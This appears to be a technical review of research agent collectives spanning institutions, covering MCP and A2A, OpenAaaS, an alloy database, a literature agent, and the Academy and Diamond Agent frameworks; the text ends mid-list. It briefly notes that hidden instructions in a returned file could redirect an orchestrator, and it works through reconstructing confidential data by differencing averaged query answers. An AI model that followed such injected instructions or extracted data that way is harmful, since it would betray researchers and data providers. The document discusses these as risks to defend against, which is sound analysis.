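# Research agents that combine services from independent providers, and the risks when such networks persist and improve

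## What a human-directed agent collective is

A human-directed agent collective is a group of AI agents and computing services that work together on a question a person has set. One agent, acting for that person, divides the question into tasks, sends them to databases, simulations, laboratory instruments or other agents, and combines the results into an answer. The services often belong to separate organisations, each with its own data, machines and terms of use. This arrangement suits scientific research because the expertise, data and equipment needed for one question are rarely all in one place.

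### The agent loop

Each agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text that continues it. The model cannot query a database or start a simulation on its own, so an ordinary program does this for it by running a loop. The program sends the model the goal, a list of available tools and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model then writes either a final answer or a request to use a tool. The program carries out any request, adds the output to the record and sends the longer record back. This cycle of planning, acting and observing repeats until the model writes a final answer, the program reaches a limit on time or money, or a person stops it. In *Agentic Services Computing*, a survey of agents that organisations offer as network services, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) credit an early design named ReAct with demonstrating this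 alternation between reasoning and action.

The model picks each step only after receiving the result of the last one, so nobody can list the steps beforehand. It retains nothing between turns except what is in the record that the program sends it, and that record contains text from outside services alongside the user's instructions. An outside service can therefore influence what the agent does next, even just by returning a wrong number.

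### One question, three institutions

Suppose a university researcher wants an alloy that keeps its strength at 1,000 °C and is also ductile, meaning it stretches or bends before breaking. This combination is hard to find because many metals that stay strong when hot are brittle at room temperature. She needs published evidence on what makes such alloys less brittle, a database of candidate compositions, and a computing cluster to simulate the promising ones. A research institute runs a literature service, an industrial laboratory owns the database, and a national computing centre operates the cluster. Kang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAaaS*, use much the same three services to motivate their system for calling services at separate institutions.

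The orchestrator is the agent that acts for the researcher. A service is any capability that others can call over a network, and its provider is the organisation that hosts it. A node is the machine at the provider's site that does the work. Some services are agents themselves, and an agent that carries out a task for another agent is a sub-agent. A collective may also have a hub, a server that lists available services and relays tasks and results.

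The orchestrator first queries the literature service about what reduces brittleness. That service is a sub-agent that searches, reads, searches again and returns a summary. According to the summary, mixtures richer in titanium, zirconium and hafnium tend to bend further. The orchestrator turns this into a filter and sends it to the database, which returns sixty compositions. It submits five of them to the cluster, and an hour later the results show that four are unstable at the target temperature. The orchestrator could loosen the filter, query the literature service about stability, or report the one remaining composition. It goes back to the literature and tries three more compositions. By evening the researcher has two candidates, with the reasons for each.

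### The older approach: writing the sequence down

Scientists combined services from separate institutions long before language models existed. In the 2000s this work was called e-science, and researchers linked "web services", programs that other programs could call over the internet. In *An Agent-based e-Science Experiment Builder*, Walton and Barker describe an astronomer who studies the brightest galaxy in each cluster of galaxies. The astronomer queries a registry for catalogues, extracts entries from X-ray, optical, infrared and radio archives, and puts them in shared storage. An analysis routine picks out the brightest galaxies, and the astronomer then either gathers more data or moves on to statistics and plots.

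Walton and Barker's language for describing how the services interact had sequence, choice, parallel steps and repetition, so an experiment could branch and loop much as the alloy search does. But someone had to write every branch before the run began, and they assumed that the experimenter already knew which services to use. The agents were proxies that passed calls to the services and had no behaviour of their own. The design treated even the scientist as a service, which the others reached through web forms.

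An orchestrator works without that script. Deng and colleagues describe the change as a move from predefined workflows to adaptive coordination among agents. The alloy search shows why people want this, since few researchers would have planned a step for rereading the literature if four of five candidates proved unstable. But researchers lose the chance to check the plan beforehand. Walton and Barker's tool let a scientist verify an experiment before running it because the experiment was already fully described. An orchestrator's full sequence of steps is available only afterwards, and only if someone kept a log. Mixed designs are possible. The university could let the orchestrator choose compositions freely but set a rule in advance that any simulation above a certain cost needs the researcher's approval.

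### Hierarchy, persistence and self-improvement

People who build these systems tend to claim several properties at once. Kang and colleagues, for instance, present a hierarchical framework and call for "specialized, persistent, and self-improving agents" to fill it. These properties need separate definitions because evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Hierarchy means one agent hands tasks to others and combines their results. Persistence means an agent's state, memory or running tasks survive the end of a session. Self-improvement means a system changes its own memory, skills, tools, workflow or model based on earlier work.

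If the orchestrator deletes its record that evening, the alloy search is hierarchical but neither persistent nor self-improving, and next month's search starts from nothing. A single agent at the computing centre, with no sub-agents, can be persistent without the other two properties. It watches a queue of simulations for three weeks, restarts the ones that crash and picks up where it left off after a reboot, but it handles the last job exactly as it handled the first. A single agent can also be self-improving without being persistent. Halfway through an afternoon of screening two hundred compositions, it finds that its screening script keeps passing brittle alloys, rewrites the script and does better on the rest, but the new script is lost when the session closes.

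That last example also shows that long-run self-improvement requires some persistence, although a collective can persist without improving itself. An improvement can reach later sessions only if the thing that changed persists.

The distinction matters because the same mistake spreads differently in each kind of system. Suppose the literature service misreads a table and reports a strength measured at 1,000 kelvin, which is 727 °C, as a strength at 1,000 °C. In a system that is only hierarchical, the error passes into the filter, the sixty compositions and the simulations, but the orchestrator loses its copy when the search ends. In a persistent system, the figure can stay in the orchestrator's memory and come up again in the spring. Deng and colleagues list stale context and memory contamination among the risks of agents that carry state, along with privacy leakage and interference between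 tasks. A self-improving orchestrator may also write a screening procedure based on the wrong figure, and later searches would then repeat the error with no reference to the paper it came from.

The number of organisations involved is a separate matter. If the university ran all three services itself, one administrator could in principle find the wrong figure and delete it everywhere, but nobody has that access when three outside providers run them.

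### Five questions about control

"Control" of the alloy search can mean at least five different things, and each is worth asking about in any system of this kind.

1. Who holds the data? The industrial laboratory keeps its table on its own machines and sends out only the rows that match a query. It still gives something away each time, and a patient client could rebuild much of the table from enough answers.
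2. Who decides what code runs? The computing centre might accept only a composition and run its own fixed program on it. Or it might accept a script from the orchestrator, which gives the researcher far more freedom and the centre far more to worry about.
3. Who issues and revokes credentials, the digital keys that let a program use a service? If the researcher leaves the university in June, someone has to cancel her orchestrator's access to the cluster, along with any access that the orchestrator passed on to a sub-agent.
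4. Who sees the requests? A run of queries about titanium-rich alloys for 1,000 °C tells the industrial laboratory, possibly a competitor, what the researcher is after. A hub that never touches the database may learn the same thing from the task descriptions.
5. Who accepts the result? The researcher accepts the two final candidates. But the orchestrator had already accepted the literature summary when it built a filter from it, and no person looked at that step.

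A provider can be in a strong position on one of these questions and a weak one on another. If the industrial laboratory keeps all its data on its own systems but runs any code it receives, it controls that data only as far as it can contain the code. Kang and colleagues promise that with OpenAaaS, raw data never leaves its owner. This answers the first question but leaves the other four open.

### What the protocols standardise

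Two open standards now handle much of the communication between an orchestrator and its services. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024, standardises how an agent finds and calls a tool. The Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that hosts the protocol, distinguishes three participants: the host is the application the user works with, the server provides tools and data, and the client is the component inside the host that connects to one server. In the alloy case, the industrial laboratory would run a server that offers, say, a composition search and lists the arguments it takes. The orchestrator's program would fetch that list, pass it to the model and send the model's call in a fixed message format.

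A shared protocol is attractive mostly because it reduces integration work. Without one, five different agent programs and three services need fifteen adapters, one for each pairing. With one, each of the eight parties implements the protocol once. In *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) regard the protocol as a response to this proliferation of adapters, and as a necessary layer but not a complete governance solution. They think that trust, unlike tool access, is not easy to standardise.

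On 28 July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers released a version that changes how information persists between requests. Earlier versions opened a session between client and server. Now every request carries what the server needs to interpret it, and the protocol itself stores nothing between requests. A server that must keep track of something gives the model an explicit label, called a handle, which the model passes back on the next call. An optional extension uses handles for long jobs. The computing centre answers a simulation request with a task handle, which the orchestrator uses to check on the job, update it or cancel it.

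A persistent system can run on a stateless protocol if the parties store the state themselves. But the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers dropped the command for listing tasks because, as they explained when they published the release candidate in May, they could not limit the list safely without sessions. An orchestrator that loses the handle to a running simulation therefore has no standard command for listing the tasks it left running at the centre.

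The July release is stricter about credentials. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification requires each server to advertise which authorisation server issues access to it, and a client may not reuse credentials registered with one issuer at another. When a response states the issuer's identity, clients must also check it before redeeming an authorisation code. This guards against attacks that mix up one issuer with another, which the maintainers consider more prevalent where a single client deals with many servers, as the alloy researcher's does. A three-week simulation can also outlive a short-lived credential. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the release documents how clients can request refresh tokens, which renew access without a new login, but access then continues until somebody remembers to end it.

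Authorisation is optional in Model Context Protocol implementations, so all of this applies only where the parties choose to use it. The specification also sets out principles of user consent, data privacy and tool safety, but states that the protocol cannot enforce them.

A second standard, Agent2Agent (A2A), covers work that one agent hands to another. Google launched it in April 2025, and its first stable version followed in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, reduces the standard to four objects. An agent card is a file in which a provider publishes its agent's identity, abilities, network address and required login method. A task is one piece of work, with its own identifier and current state. The agents exchange messages while the task runs, and an artifact is what the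 task produces. The orchestrator would read the literature agent's card and open a task. The task might move from "working" to "input required" while the literature agent waits to learn whether "ductile" refers to room temperature, and then to "completed", with the summary attached.

The orchestrator sees none of the literature agent's tools, memory, model or plan. This is by design, as version 0.2.1 of the A2A Protocol already named cooperation without access to another agent's internals as a goal. The arrangement lets the institute keep its methods private, but Xiong and colleagues note that it also makes debugging, verification and assigning liability harder. They expect production use to need richer audit trails than the protocol guarantees. It can also hide whether an agent persists or improves itself. If the literature agent rewrote its search procedure last week, the orchestrator could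 send the same task and get a different answer with no explanation. The protocol's stable version added signed cards, which let a client verify the identity behind a card but not whether the card's claims are true.

Of the five questions, the protocols help most with the one about credentials and least with the one about accepting results. Both standards let the provider decide what a service returns and what code it runs. MCP now standardizes the names of the identifiers used to trace a call from server to server in logs, but each provider still decides what to record and who can see it. The "completed" status that the orchestrator receives means only that the literature agent has finished. The university and the institute have to settle between themselves whether the summary is right and who is responsible for it if the alloy cracks.

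## OpenAaaS: calling services at separate institutions

MCP and A2A specify the format of messages between an orchestrator and a service, but not which provider gets a task or how the task reaches a machine behind a laboratory's firewall. OpenAaaS, open-source software from a group at Beihang University and the Tianmushan Laboratory in China, handles both. Kang and colleagues, who described it in May 2026, summarize its principle as "code flows, data stays still". The provider keeps its data on its own machines, and the request goes to those machines.

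The usual alternative is a central platform to which everyone uploads data. Kang and colleagues argue that many laboratories cannot use one because confidentiality agreements, export controls or firewalls stop them from moving their data. Even where copying is allowed, files lose metadata in conversion and versions diverge. OpenAaaS has three parts and no shared data store. The orchestrator can be any general-purpose agent, such as Claude Code, Codex or Kimi CLI. The hub is a small server program with a built-in database. The third part is a node program that each provider installs next to its data.

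### The route of one task

Suppose the industrial laboratory from the alloy search wants to offer its table of compositions through OpenAaaS. Kang and colleagues explain in the project's README that a hub administrator must first create an entry for the service, which yields a single-use registration token. The laboratory then installs the node program, registers with the token and receives its own key. The hub also needs a description of the service that covers the requests it accepts, its input and output formats, the level of evidence behind its answers and some examples. An agent should be able to call the service using only this description.

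The researcher's orchestrator also registers under a client name and gets an API key, a secret string that identifies it to the hub. If the orchestrator already uses MCP, an adapter translates for it. The OpenAaaS package page lists fourteen tools in the adapter, including tools for registering, cancelling a running task and downloading results.

Finding a service takes up to three stages. The orchestrator first fetches a short list with each service's name, subject tag, one-line description and current capacity. It then requests full instructions only for the services it is considering. For a complicated task, it can also send a preliminary request and get back questions or suggested parameters before the real run. These stages limit how much documentation goes into the record that the orchestrator's program sends to the model on every turn. Full documentation for fifty services could fill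 much of that record before any work began.

The orchestrator submits a task mostly in prose. Glama, an online directory of MCP tools, lists two required fields for *submit_task*: the service's identifier and a written task. The orchestrator can also add instructions about the output and attach files. In the alloy search, it might ask for compositions rich in titanium, zirconium and hafnium, ranked by predicted ductility, with the top twenty in a spreadsheet.

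The hub puts the task in a queue. The laboratory's node contacts the hub at short intervals and collects any waiting work. The node opens the connection because laboratory firewalls commonly block incoming ones. It also sends regular "heartbeat" messages about its load and health. When these stop, the hub marks the node as offline and moves its queued tasks to another node that offers the same service, if there is one.

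For each task, the node starts a new Docker container, a closed-off environment with its own files and programs. The container receives the instructions and input files, and accesses the laboratory's data through folders the laboratory has connected to it. An agent inside does the work within limits on processor use, memory and time. The node then uploads the result to the hub, and the orchestrator, which has been checking the task's status, downloads it. Kang and colleagues report that this routing adds a fixed delay of about 550 milliseconds.

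The task does not depend on the researcher's session. She could submit it on Monday, shut the orchestrator down and fetch the result on Thursday. She would need to keep the task's identifier, because none of the adapter's fourteen tools lists a client's earlier tasks. The running task persists, but the agents at both ends may still retain no memory afterwards.

### Who controls the task

The five questions about control have different answers for the researcher, the hub's operator and the provider.

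| Question | Researcher | Hub operator | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data? | Sends out her own task text and input files | Stores input and result files, for seven days by default | Keeps the raw data and chooses what to return |
| Who decides what code runs? | Chooses the orchestrator and words the task | Runs only the hub software | Chooses the programs in the container and its limits |
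| Who issues credentials? | Holds a client key | Issues the keys and creates the services | Holds a node key |
| Who sees the requests? | Sees her own tasks | Can view every task | Sees the tasks that reach its own service |
| Who accepts the result? | Judges the final answer | Relays results without checking them | Runs whatever checks it has built in |

The promise that raw data never leaves its owner covers the provider's data, not the researcher's. If she attaches a spreadsheet of unpublished compositions, the file goes to the hub, which accepts files of up to 50 MB by default, and then to the provider. Kang and colleagues specify HTTPS for every connection, which protects the file on its way to and from the hub, but they describe no encryption that would stop the hub's operator from opening it there. The operator can therefore learn from the researcher's files as well as her task descriptions.

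It therefore matters who runs the hub. If the industrial laboratory ran it, the laboratory would see the researcher's questions to the literature institute and the computing centre as well as those to its own database.

Language models add another place where data can go. The program inside the container has to send the model any data it needs to reason about, so if the provider's agent uses a commercial model over the internet, rows from the table go to that company even though the full table stays with the provider. Kang and colleagues do not say where the models behind their alloy service run. An orchestrator such as Claude Code creates the same problem on the researcher's side, since it normally sends the task and the results to a model on the vendor's servers. A provider that takes the principle seriously would need to run a model on its own hardware or have a contract with the model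 company that its data agreements allow.

The slogan "code flows" somewhat overstates what the researcher can send, which is mainly a written request. The provider chooses the container image, the bundle of programs that the container starts with, and neither the client nor the hub can change the container's resource limits. But the researcher's wording still influences what runs, because an agent reads the request and, in the alloy service, writes database queries and trains statistical models to fulfil it. A provider that gives this agent more freedom relies more on the container for safety. Kang and colleagues concede that the container may not always isolate the agent. They also say that the architecture does not remove the risks of tampered container images and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from the behaviour of shared hardware.

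Credentials are the weakest part of the design as published. An agent without any plug-in can read the instructions at the public hub's address without logging in and then register itself, so no person has to handle the key. The client code in Glama's *list_services* sends the key with each request, and one version keeps it in a configuration file. Anyone with a copy of the file can act as that client. Kang and colleagues explain how the hub issues keys but not how it revokes them, for example when a researcher leaves her university. They also give no way for an orchestrator to pass a sub-agent a key with fewer permissions than its own. The adapter has a tool for changing the registered client name, so a name in a log is rather poor evidence of who made a request.

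The hub logs submissions, assignments, completions and file transfers, with times and actor identifiers. Any record of what the agent did inside the container exists only at the provider, so anyone investigating a failure across several organisations would have to combine several logs.

Nobody at the hub checks whether a result is correct. A returned file can do more harm than a wrong number because its text enters the orchestrator's record, where hidden instructions could redirect the next step. Kang and colleagues also list this risk and leave it to operators to filter what their models read.

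### A 17-terabyte alloy database

The larger of the two case studies is a database of high-entropy alloys, which mix several metals in substantial amounts instead of adding a little of each to one main metal. It covers all 5,005 combinations of six metals chosen from fifteen. Varying the proportions produces about 5.4 × 10¹⁰ compositions, or roughly eleven million for each combination. Every composition has 194 descriptors, computed numbers that characterise the alloy. The database takes up 17.4 TB, and Kang and colleagues calculate that downloading it over a 100-megabit connection would take more than 17.7 days.

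For data of this size the case for computing on the spot is strong even if nothing is secret. The service also enforces five rules of its own, separate from the general OpenAaaS software:

1. Clients may not download or copy the raw database in full. They send tasks, and the node does the computing.
2. The node returns only the smallest result that satisfies the task.
3. No outside user or agent touches the database files, storage structures or indexes directly.
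4. The full set of 194 descriptors stays inside by default, and an administrator must authorise the release of anything that would expose the structure of the whole database.
5. Users share processors, memory and bandwidth, but the node keeps their tasks, cached results and intermediate data apart.

The service appears as a single unit to the researcher's orchestrator, but it contains its own hierarchy, in which a coordinating agent directs three sub-agents. The first turns the written task into a database query. It has to treat Mo-Nb-Ta-W and W-Ta-Nb-Mo as the same set of metals, which simple text matching would not do. The second trains a model on the rows the query returns, tests it on portions of the data held out from training, and attaches error estimates to its predictions. The third writes the report. All of them work in a container that can read the database but not alter it.

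When a query returns too few rows to train a model, the service can widen the range of concentrations, include neighbouring elements or relax the requirements on the alloy's phase, meaning its crystal structure. A careful analyst would do the same and report the change. If the service's report does not state the change prominently, an orchestrator that requested one kind of alloy may accept an answer about a broader group. The service does preserve its intermediate steps, but at the provider's end.

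For the demonstration, Kang and colleagues asked whether changing the proportions could improve the room-temperature plasticity of alloys of molybdenum, niobium, tantalum and tungsten. These four metals resist heat well but tend to form brittle alloys. The service screened all 55 combinations formed by adding two of the database's other eleven metals to these four. It recommended adding aluminium and hafnium. In that system, 9.80% of compositions counted as highly ductile, 10.7 times the share in the comparison system, which had titanium in place of aluminium.

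These percentages are based on predictions. The database holds computed descriptors and a trained model's estimates of how far each alloy would deform under compression, and nobody reports making the recommended alloy. The researchers asked about proportions in a four-metal alloy, but the database contains six-metal alloys, so the answer covers only versions with two more metals. Kang and colleagues say that the service narrows the field faster than experience-guided trial and error, which seems likely for a space this large, but they give no figures for a human search.

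The reply was about 2.3 MB, nearly seven orders of magnitude smaller than the database. This is a convincing demonstration that the work can move to the data.

### What small answers give away

The 2.3 MB figure measures traffic, not secrecy, and it becomes less useful for judging safety as datasets get smaller and more valuable. A reply of that size has room for almost 290,000 numbers at eight bytes each. Copying the 17.4 TB database would take more than seven million such replies. But the industrial laboratory's confidential table might hold 400 alloys with fifty measurements apiece, or 20,000 numbers, and a single reply could carry all of them fourteen times over.

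Suppose the laboratory sees this and answers only with averages. A client asks for the mean elongation (the percentage by which an alloy stretches before it breaks) of ten alloys and gets 12.0%. The client then asks for the mean of nine of the ten and gets 11.5%. The ten elongations add up to 120 and the nine add up to 103.5, so the tenth alloy stretches by 16.5%.

The laboratory never sent that number or the table itself, and neither reply looks sensitive. A client can extend the method to the whole table, because each average is a linear equation in the unknown values, and exact averages for enough well-chosen groups let the client solve for every alloy in them. Statistical offices have long faced the same problem with census tables.

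Rounding offers some protection. If the laboratory rounds each average to one decimal place, each answer can be off by up to 0.05 percentage points, and the figure for the tenth alloy by as much as 10 × 0.05 + 9 × 0.05 = 0.95. A competitor can still tell that the alloy is unusually ductile. With groups of 1,000 and 999, the possible error grows to about 100 percentage points, which makes the subtraction useless. Rounding answers and refusing small groups together therefore protect a laboratory much better than either does alone, although a client who asks many overlapping questions can narrow the range again.

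Kang and colleagues say that the rule on minimal return reduces the risk of someone rebuilding the data step by step through repeated queries. The rule seems unlikely to help much here, because each reply in the example is already minimal, a single number in answer to one question. The leak comes from comparing the replies to two requests. To prevent it, the node would have to keep a record of each client's questions and refuse any that differs from an earlier one by a single alloy. Even then, two clients could split the questions between them and pool the answers, or one person could try to register under two names. The fifth rule, which keeps users' tasks apart for good reasons, would make such a pattern harder to detect if it also keeps their query histories apart.

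The alloy service trains models on its data and returns their predictions. These predictions also carry information, because a client who collects enough of them can train a rough copy of the model.

Near-data execution is still useful, because a provider that computes answers on its own machines can count requests, round results and cut a client off. It loses these options once it hands over a file. But someone has to build these defences and then test them by attacking them, and Kang and colleagues report no attempt to reconstruct part of the database. Their demonstration would have been a mild test anyway, since this database contains no proprietary experimental data, and a small table that a competitor would pay for would be a harder one.

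### A literature service and its scores

The second case study is a working version of the literature agent in the alloy search. *Skill-Contracted Agents for Evidence-Aware Materials Literature Analysis* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind it, AlphaAgent, which answers questions from an index of more than 300,000 metallurgy papers.

The ordinary method, retrieval-augmented generation, searches an index once and has a language model write an answer from the best-matching passages. It often fails in metallurgy because the same term can mean different things in different alloys, and because a passage can describe the right alloy after the wrong heat treatment. AlphaAgent rewrites the user's question as a search phrase, then checks whether the passages fit the question on four points: the material, the property, the processing and the kind of analysis. If they don't fit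 on any one of these, it revises the phrase and searches again, up to a fixed number of attempts. It then writes the answer using only the evidence from the best attempt.

Li and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why room-temperature strength is a poor guide to the creep resistance of superalloys. Creep is the slow deformation of a metal under a steady load, mostly at high temperature. The first search returns general discussions of high-temperature strength. The second adds words about mechanisms, but the passages are still too general. The third includes the names of the specific processes that change the metal's internal structure, and it returns papers that explain them.

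A separate procedure writes longer reports from the full text of selected papers. It starts only if the search has produced valid evidence, and if it cannot read a paper, it skips that paper and continues with the rest. Before a report is released, a program checks that every required section is present, that the figures match the source files and that the text includes the limits of the evidence. A complete report that misstates a result would still pass these checks.

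Li and colleagues tested the answers, but not the long reports, with 40 questions they wrote. Half called for deep analysis across several studies and half were more general. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in materials science scored the answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, coverage, depth of explanation, caution about the limits of the evidence, and readability. For each question, they saw four anonymous answers in random order: one from AlphaAgent, one from a single-pass baseline with the same language model and index, and one each from GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6, general models that had no access to the index.

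| Type of question | AlphaAgent | Single-pass baseline | GPT-5.5 | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep analysis | 4.66 | 2.67 | 4.05 | 3.96 |
| General | 4.46 | 2.58 | 3.96 | 4.08 |

Kang and colleagues had already published these averages in May, citing a study still in preparation and without saying who scored the answers. The July paper provides most of the missing information, but not the number of reviewers, how far they agreed or any margin of error. Even so, the two-point difference between AlphaAgent and the baseline is hard to attribute to chance. Chance is harder to rule out for the 0.61-point difference between AlphaAgent and GPT-5.5 on twenty questions.

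The comparison with the baseline is also fairer, because the model and the papers are the same and only the procedure changes. But we can't tell which part of the procedure produced the two-point gain. AlphaAgent rewrites the question, checks the evidence, searches again and selects among attempts, and Li and colleagues did not test these steps separately. AlphaAgent also gets several searches, while the baseline gets one. The comparison with GPT-5.5 can't isolate the effect of the procedure, because AlphaAgent has an index that GPT-5.5 lacked and Li and colleagues do not name the language model inside AlphaAgent.

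The baseline's score is perhaps the most useful result for anyone building such a service, because the baseline could draw on 300,000 papers and still did far worse than two models that had none. Li and colleagues found that some of its answers merely summarised the retrieved passages and others relied on examples from unrelated alloys. Access to a literature index therefore doesn't guarantee a good answer, and an orchestrator that picks a literature service from a one-line description has little basis for distinguishing a good one from a bad one.

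AlphaAgent did best of all on caution about the limits of its evidence, with 4.85 on the deep questions. If it warns that most of the evidence concerns cast alloys, an orchestrator could search again before building a filter for printed ones. But the reviewers were experts reading finished answers, and nobody measured whether an orchestrator would pass the warning on to the next step, where a small error can start to compound. AlphaAgent's four checks on the evidence also might not have caught the mistake in the alloy search, where the literature service read 1,000 kelvin as 1,000 °C, because the material, property, processing and kind of analysis were all correct and the error was in the unit.

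### What remains untested

Each case study uses one service from the research group that built OpenAaaS. The literature study's six authors all co-wrote the OpenAaaS paper. The AlphaAgent scores measure the literature system on its own and do not depend on a hub or a second institution. The alloy task did pass through OpenAaaS, but only from a client to a node and back.

Neither case tests the framework's intended use, which is to chain services across institutions, such as a literature service at one, a database at a second and a computing cluster at a third. A chain could fail in ways that a single call cannot. The database might define ductility differently from the papers. The cluster might go offline after the orchestrator has paid for the first two steps. The orchestrator might incorrectly combine sound results from two providers. Kang and colleagues show that each link can work when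 its developers use it, which is a reasonable first step, but the hardest part, running a whole chain, remains untested.

OpenAaaS as published has no self-improvement, although Kang and colleagues envision collectives that improve themselves. Both services revise their searches when the first attempt is poor, but only within one task. Neither paper describes a way for a service to change its procedure for the next client based on what went wrong with the last. The published system is hierarchical and its tasks outlive a session, but it provides no evidence about what happens when such a network learns.

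Kang and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They have tested the system with tens of nodes at once, and expect that thousands would need a different way of routing tasks and perhaps a different database in the hub. Orchestrators find services by subject tags, so a search for "ductility" could miss a service that its provider filed under "plasticity". OpenAaaS doesn't enforce a quality standard, so a node can advertise a capability and return inconsistent or wrong results. Kang and colleagues propose remedies such as reputation scores, cross-checks between services and shared benchmarks, but these don't exist yet. The hub's log can help to reconstruct an incident but cannot stop anyone from taking data out. OpenAaaS leaves detailed access control to each provider.

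### Trust, one service at a time

Given these gaps, Kang and colleagues suggest that two institutions start with something harmless, such as searches of open literature, rather than trust the network as a whole. As confidence grows, the institutions can decide separately on each more valuable service, starting with proprietary descriptors and then perhaps adding synthesis experiments or time on expensive instruments. The software at least partly supports this, since the service list in Glama's copy of the client code shows each service's access type and whether the client has permission to use it.

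This is a sensible way to start, because a university and a company can spend months negotiating a general data agreement, while a trial with open papers does little harm to either if it goes badly. The company also learns practical things during the trial, such as whether the university's orchestrator floods the service with requests or sends malformed files.

A client's good conduct with open literature is weak evidence of how it would treat the company's secret table, because the client had no reason to copy open literature. It is just as hard for the university to trust a provider. The university may be satisfied with fifty answers from a literature service, but the provider could then change the model behind the service. Without reputation scores or benchmarks, people at the two institutions would have to keep checking samples of results by hand.

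A provider can open its services one by one, but the task text and files for all of them pass through the same hub server, whose operator can view every task from the first day. An institution can avoid this by running its own hub, which the project's README describes as a standard use. The OpenAaaS adapter can store the addresses of several hubs, so the researcher's orchestrator could search open papers through the public hub and reach the industrial laboratory's table through the laboratory's own. The laboratory would then see all of the second search, including anything the researcher attached, while the public hub's operator would see none of it.

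## Academy and Diamond Agent: agents that keep running across computing facilities

An OpenAaaS task can keep running after the researcher's session ends, but the orchestrator that submitted it stops, so someone has to restart it. That is tolerable for a single database query, but a search that alternates between simulation and analysis for weeks needs an agent that stays running or restarts automatically.

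Supercomputers make this harder because they run work in batches. A user logs in to a shared machine, called a login node, and submits a job with a request for processors and a time limit. Scheduling software holds the job in a queue until enough processors are free, which can take seconds or days, and stops the job if it reaches its time limit. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a roadmap from the research community, notes that tools built around a request and a reply are poorly suited to such long jobs. An Academy agent stays running near the machines it uses, while a Diamond Agent shuts down after submitting a job, and a separate service restarts it when there is something to decide.

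### How Academy represents an agent

Academy is open-source Python software from the University of Chicago and Argonne National Laboratory. *Empowering Scientific Workflows with Federated Agents* (Pauloski, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent by its local state, which is whatever the agent stores, and its behaviour, which consists of actions and control loops. Actions are procedures that other agents or programs may request. A control loop is a procedure the agent runs unprompted, for example every ten minutes or whenever a new file appears. An Academy agent may use a language model to decide what to do but doesn't have to, so "agent" has a broader meaning here than in the alloy search.

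The computing centre in that search could run an Academy agent whose state is a list of compositions, each waiting, running or finished. It might offer two actions, one that adds a composition and one that returns the best result so far. Its control loop would check the simulations and resubmit any that had crashed, so the work could continue while everyone else was offline. Without the loop, the program would be what computer scientists call an actor, which holds state but does nothing until it receives a message.

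To create this agent, a programmer writes an ordinary Python class and marks each method as an action or a control loop. If an action fails, the agent returns the error to the caller and keeps running, but an error in a control loop shuts down the agent unless the programmer has chosen otherwise.

Messages go through an exchange, a service that gives every agent a mailbox. When the orchestrator requests an action, the software first tries to connect directly to the centre's agent. If a firewall blocks the connection or the agent is offline, the message waits in a store that both sides can reach. A mailbox stays open and accepts messages while its agent is temporarily down, such as during maintenance, but closes and returns an error once the agent has stopped for good, so the orchestrator can tell the two cases apart. Pauloski and colleagues consider A2A impractical for many scientific workflows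 because it requires each agent to run its own web endpoint.

The mailbox preserves requests but not the agent's memory. Academy can automatically restart an agent that crashes, but the programmer has to decide what state to save, how often and where. Academy's included tool for saving state writes to the local file system, so an agent that restarts on another machine would need access to the same files. Without them, it would still receive the messages that arrived while it was down, but it would lose the results it had already collected.

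### Academy's tests and applications

Pauloski and colleagues compared Academy with Dask and Ray, two established frameworks for parallel computing in Python, on Argonne's Aurora supercomputer.

| Measure | Academy | Dask | Ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to start 3,328 agents | 7.6 s | 23.4 s | 3.2 s |
| Average round trip for a 10 KB message | 385 µs | 1,186 µs | 526 µs |
| Most actions one agent could request per second | 3,400 | 185 | 14,100 |

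Ray starts large numbers of agents and sends them work faster than Academy does, but this hardly matters for research, since one simulation can take an hour. Moving data between sites adds more delay. When an action includes a large file, Academy can send a short reference and let the receiving agent fetch the file directly. For 100 MB messages between a workstation and Aurora, this cut the time by 78.8%.

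The most realistic of the three applications is a search for metal-organic frameworks, porous materials that can capture carbon dioxide. Six agents divide the work. One generates candidate molecules, others assemble them into frameworks, test their stability and estimate how much gas they absorb, and one keeps the database. The agents ran on Aurora, on Polaris (another Argonne machine) and on the Chameleon research cloud. Over three hours, each agent requested more processors as work arrived, and two of them released processors when they had less to do. Three agents used batch jobs with a 60-minute limit. When a job expired, the agent submitted another, and the interrupted simulations started again in the new job. This let the search continue past the limit, although some computing was repeated.

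In another application, more than 1,500 agents on Aurora each trained a small model and exchanged it with neighbouring agents, without a central coordinating program. The third application used two language models to write, answer and score multiple-choice questions from ten papers in about 15 minutes. All three show that the agents can communicate and divide work. Pauloski and colleagues report timings and task counts, but not whether the materials or the exam questions were any good.

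A more recent deployment, described in *Exploring the Genesis Platform Capabilities to Accelerate Scientific Discovery in OPAL* (2026), runs one Academy agent on a login node of the Frontier supercomputer and another in the Genesis Platform, which provides services shared by several facilities. The developers changed the message store without changing the agents' code. They also found that no single orchestrator could span both facilities, so agents on either side of an institutional boundary may have to cooperate as equals.

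### Diamond Agent: stopping while the job runs

A permanently running agent has drawbacks on a login node, where it takes up capacity that other users share. Some computing centres have restricted AI agents there for this reason, according to Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diamond Agent*. In their system, a coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex runs on the researcher's own computer and reaches several supercomputers through one service. A job takes the following route:

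1. The agent describes what the job needs as a range, such as 4 to 64 processors. A language model may draft the range.
2. Fixed rules exclude every machine that the researcher may not use, that lacks the right hardware or that would exceed her budget there.
3. For each remaining option, the service estimates the completion time as *C* = *W* + *R* + *E*, where *W* is the wait in the queue, *R* is the running time and *E* is the time needed to prepare the software. It picks the option with the lowest *C*.
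4. The service submits the job and returns a handle. The agent can then shut down.
5. The service watches the job, retries it a limited number of times if it fails, and can move it to another machine if it is still waiting.
6. When the job finishes, or runs into a problem that the rules can't solve, the service records an event and restarts the agent with a short summary. The summary includes the job's new state, the location of the results and the permitted next actions.

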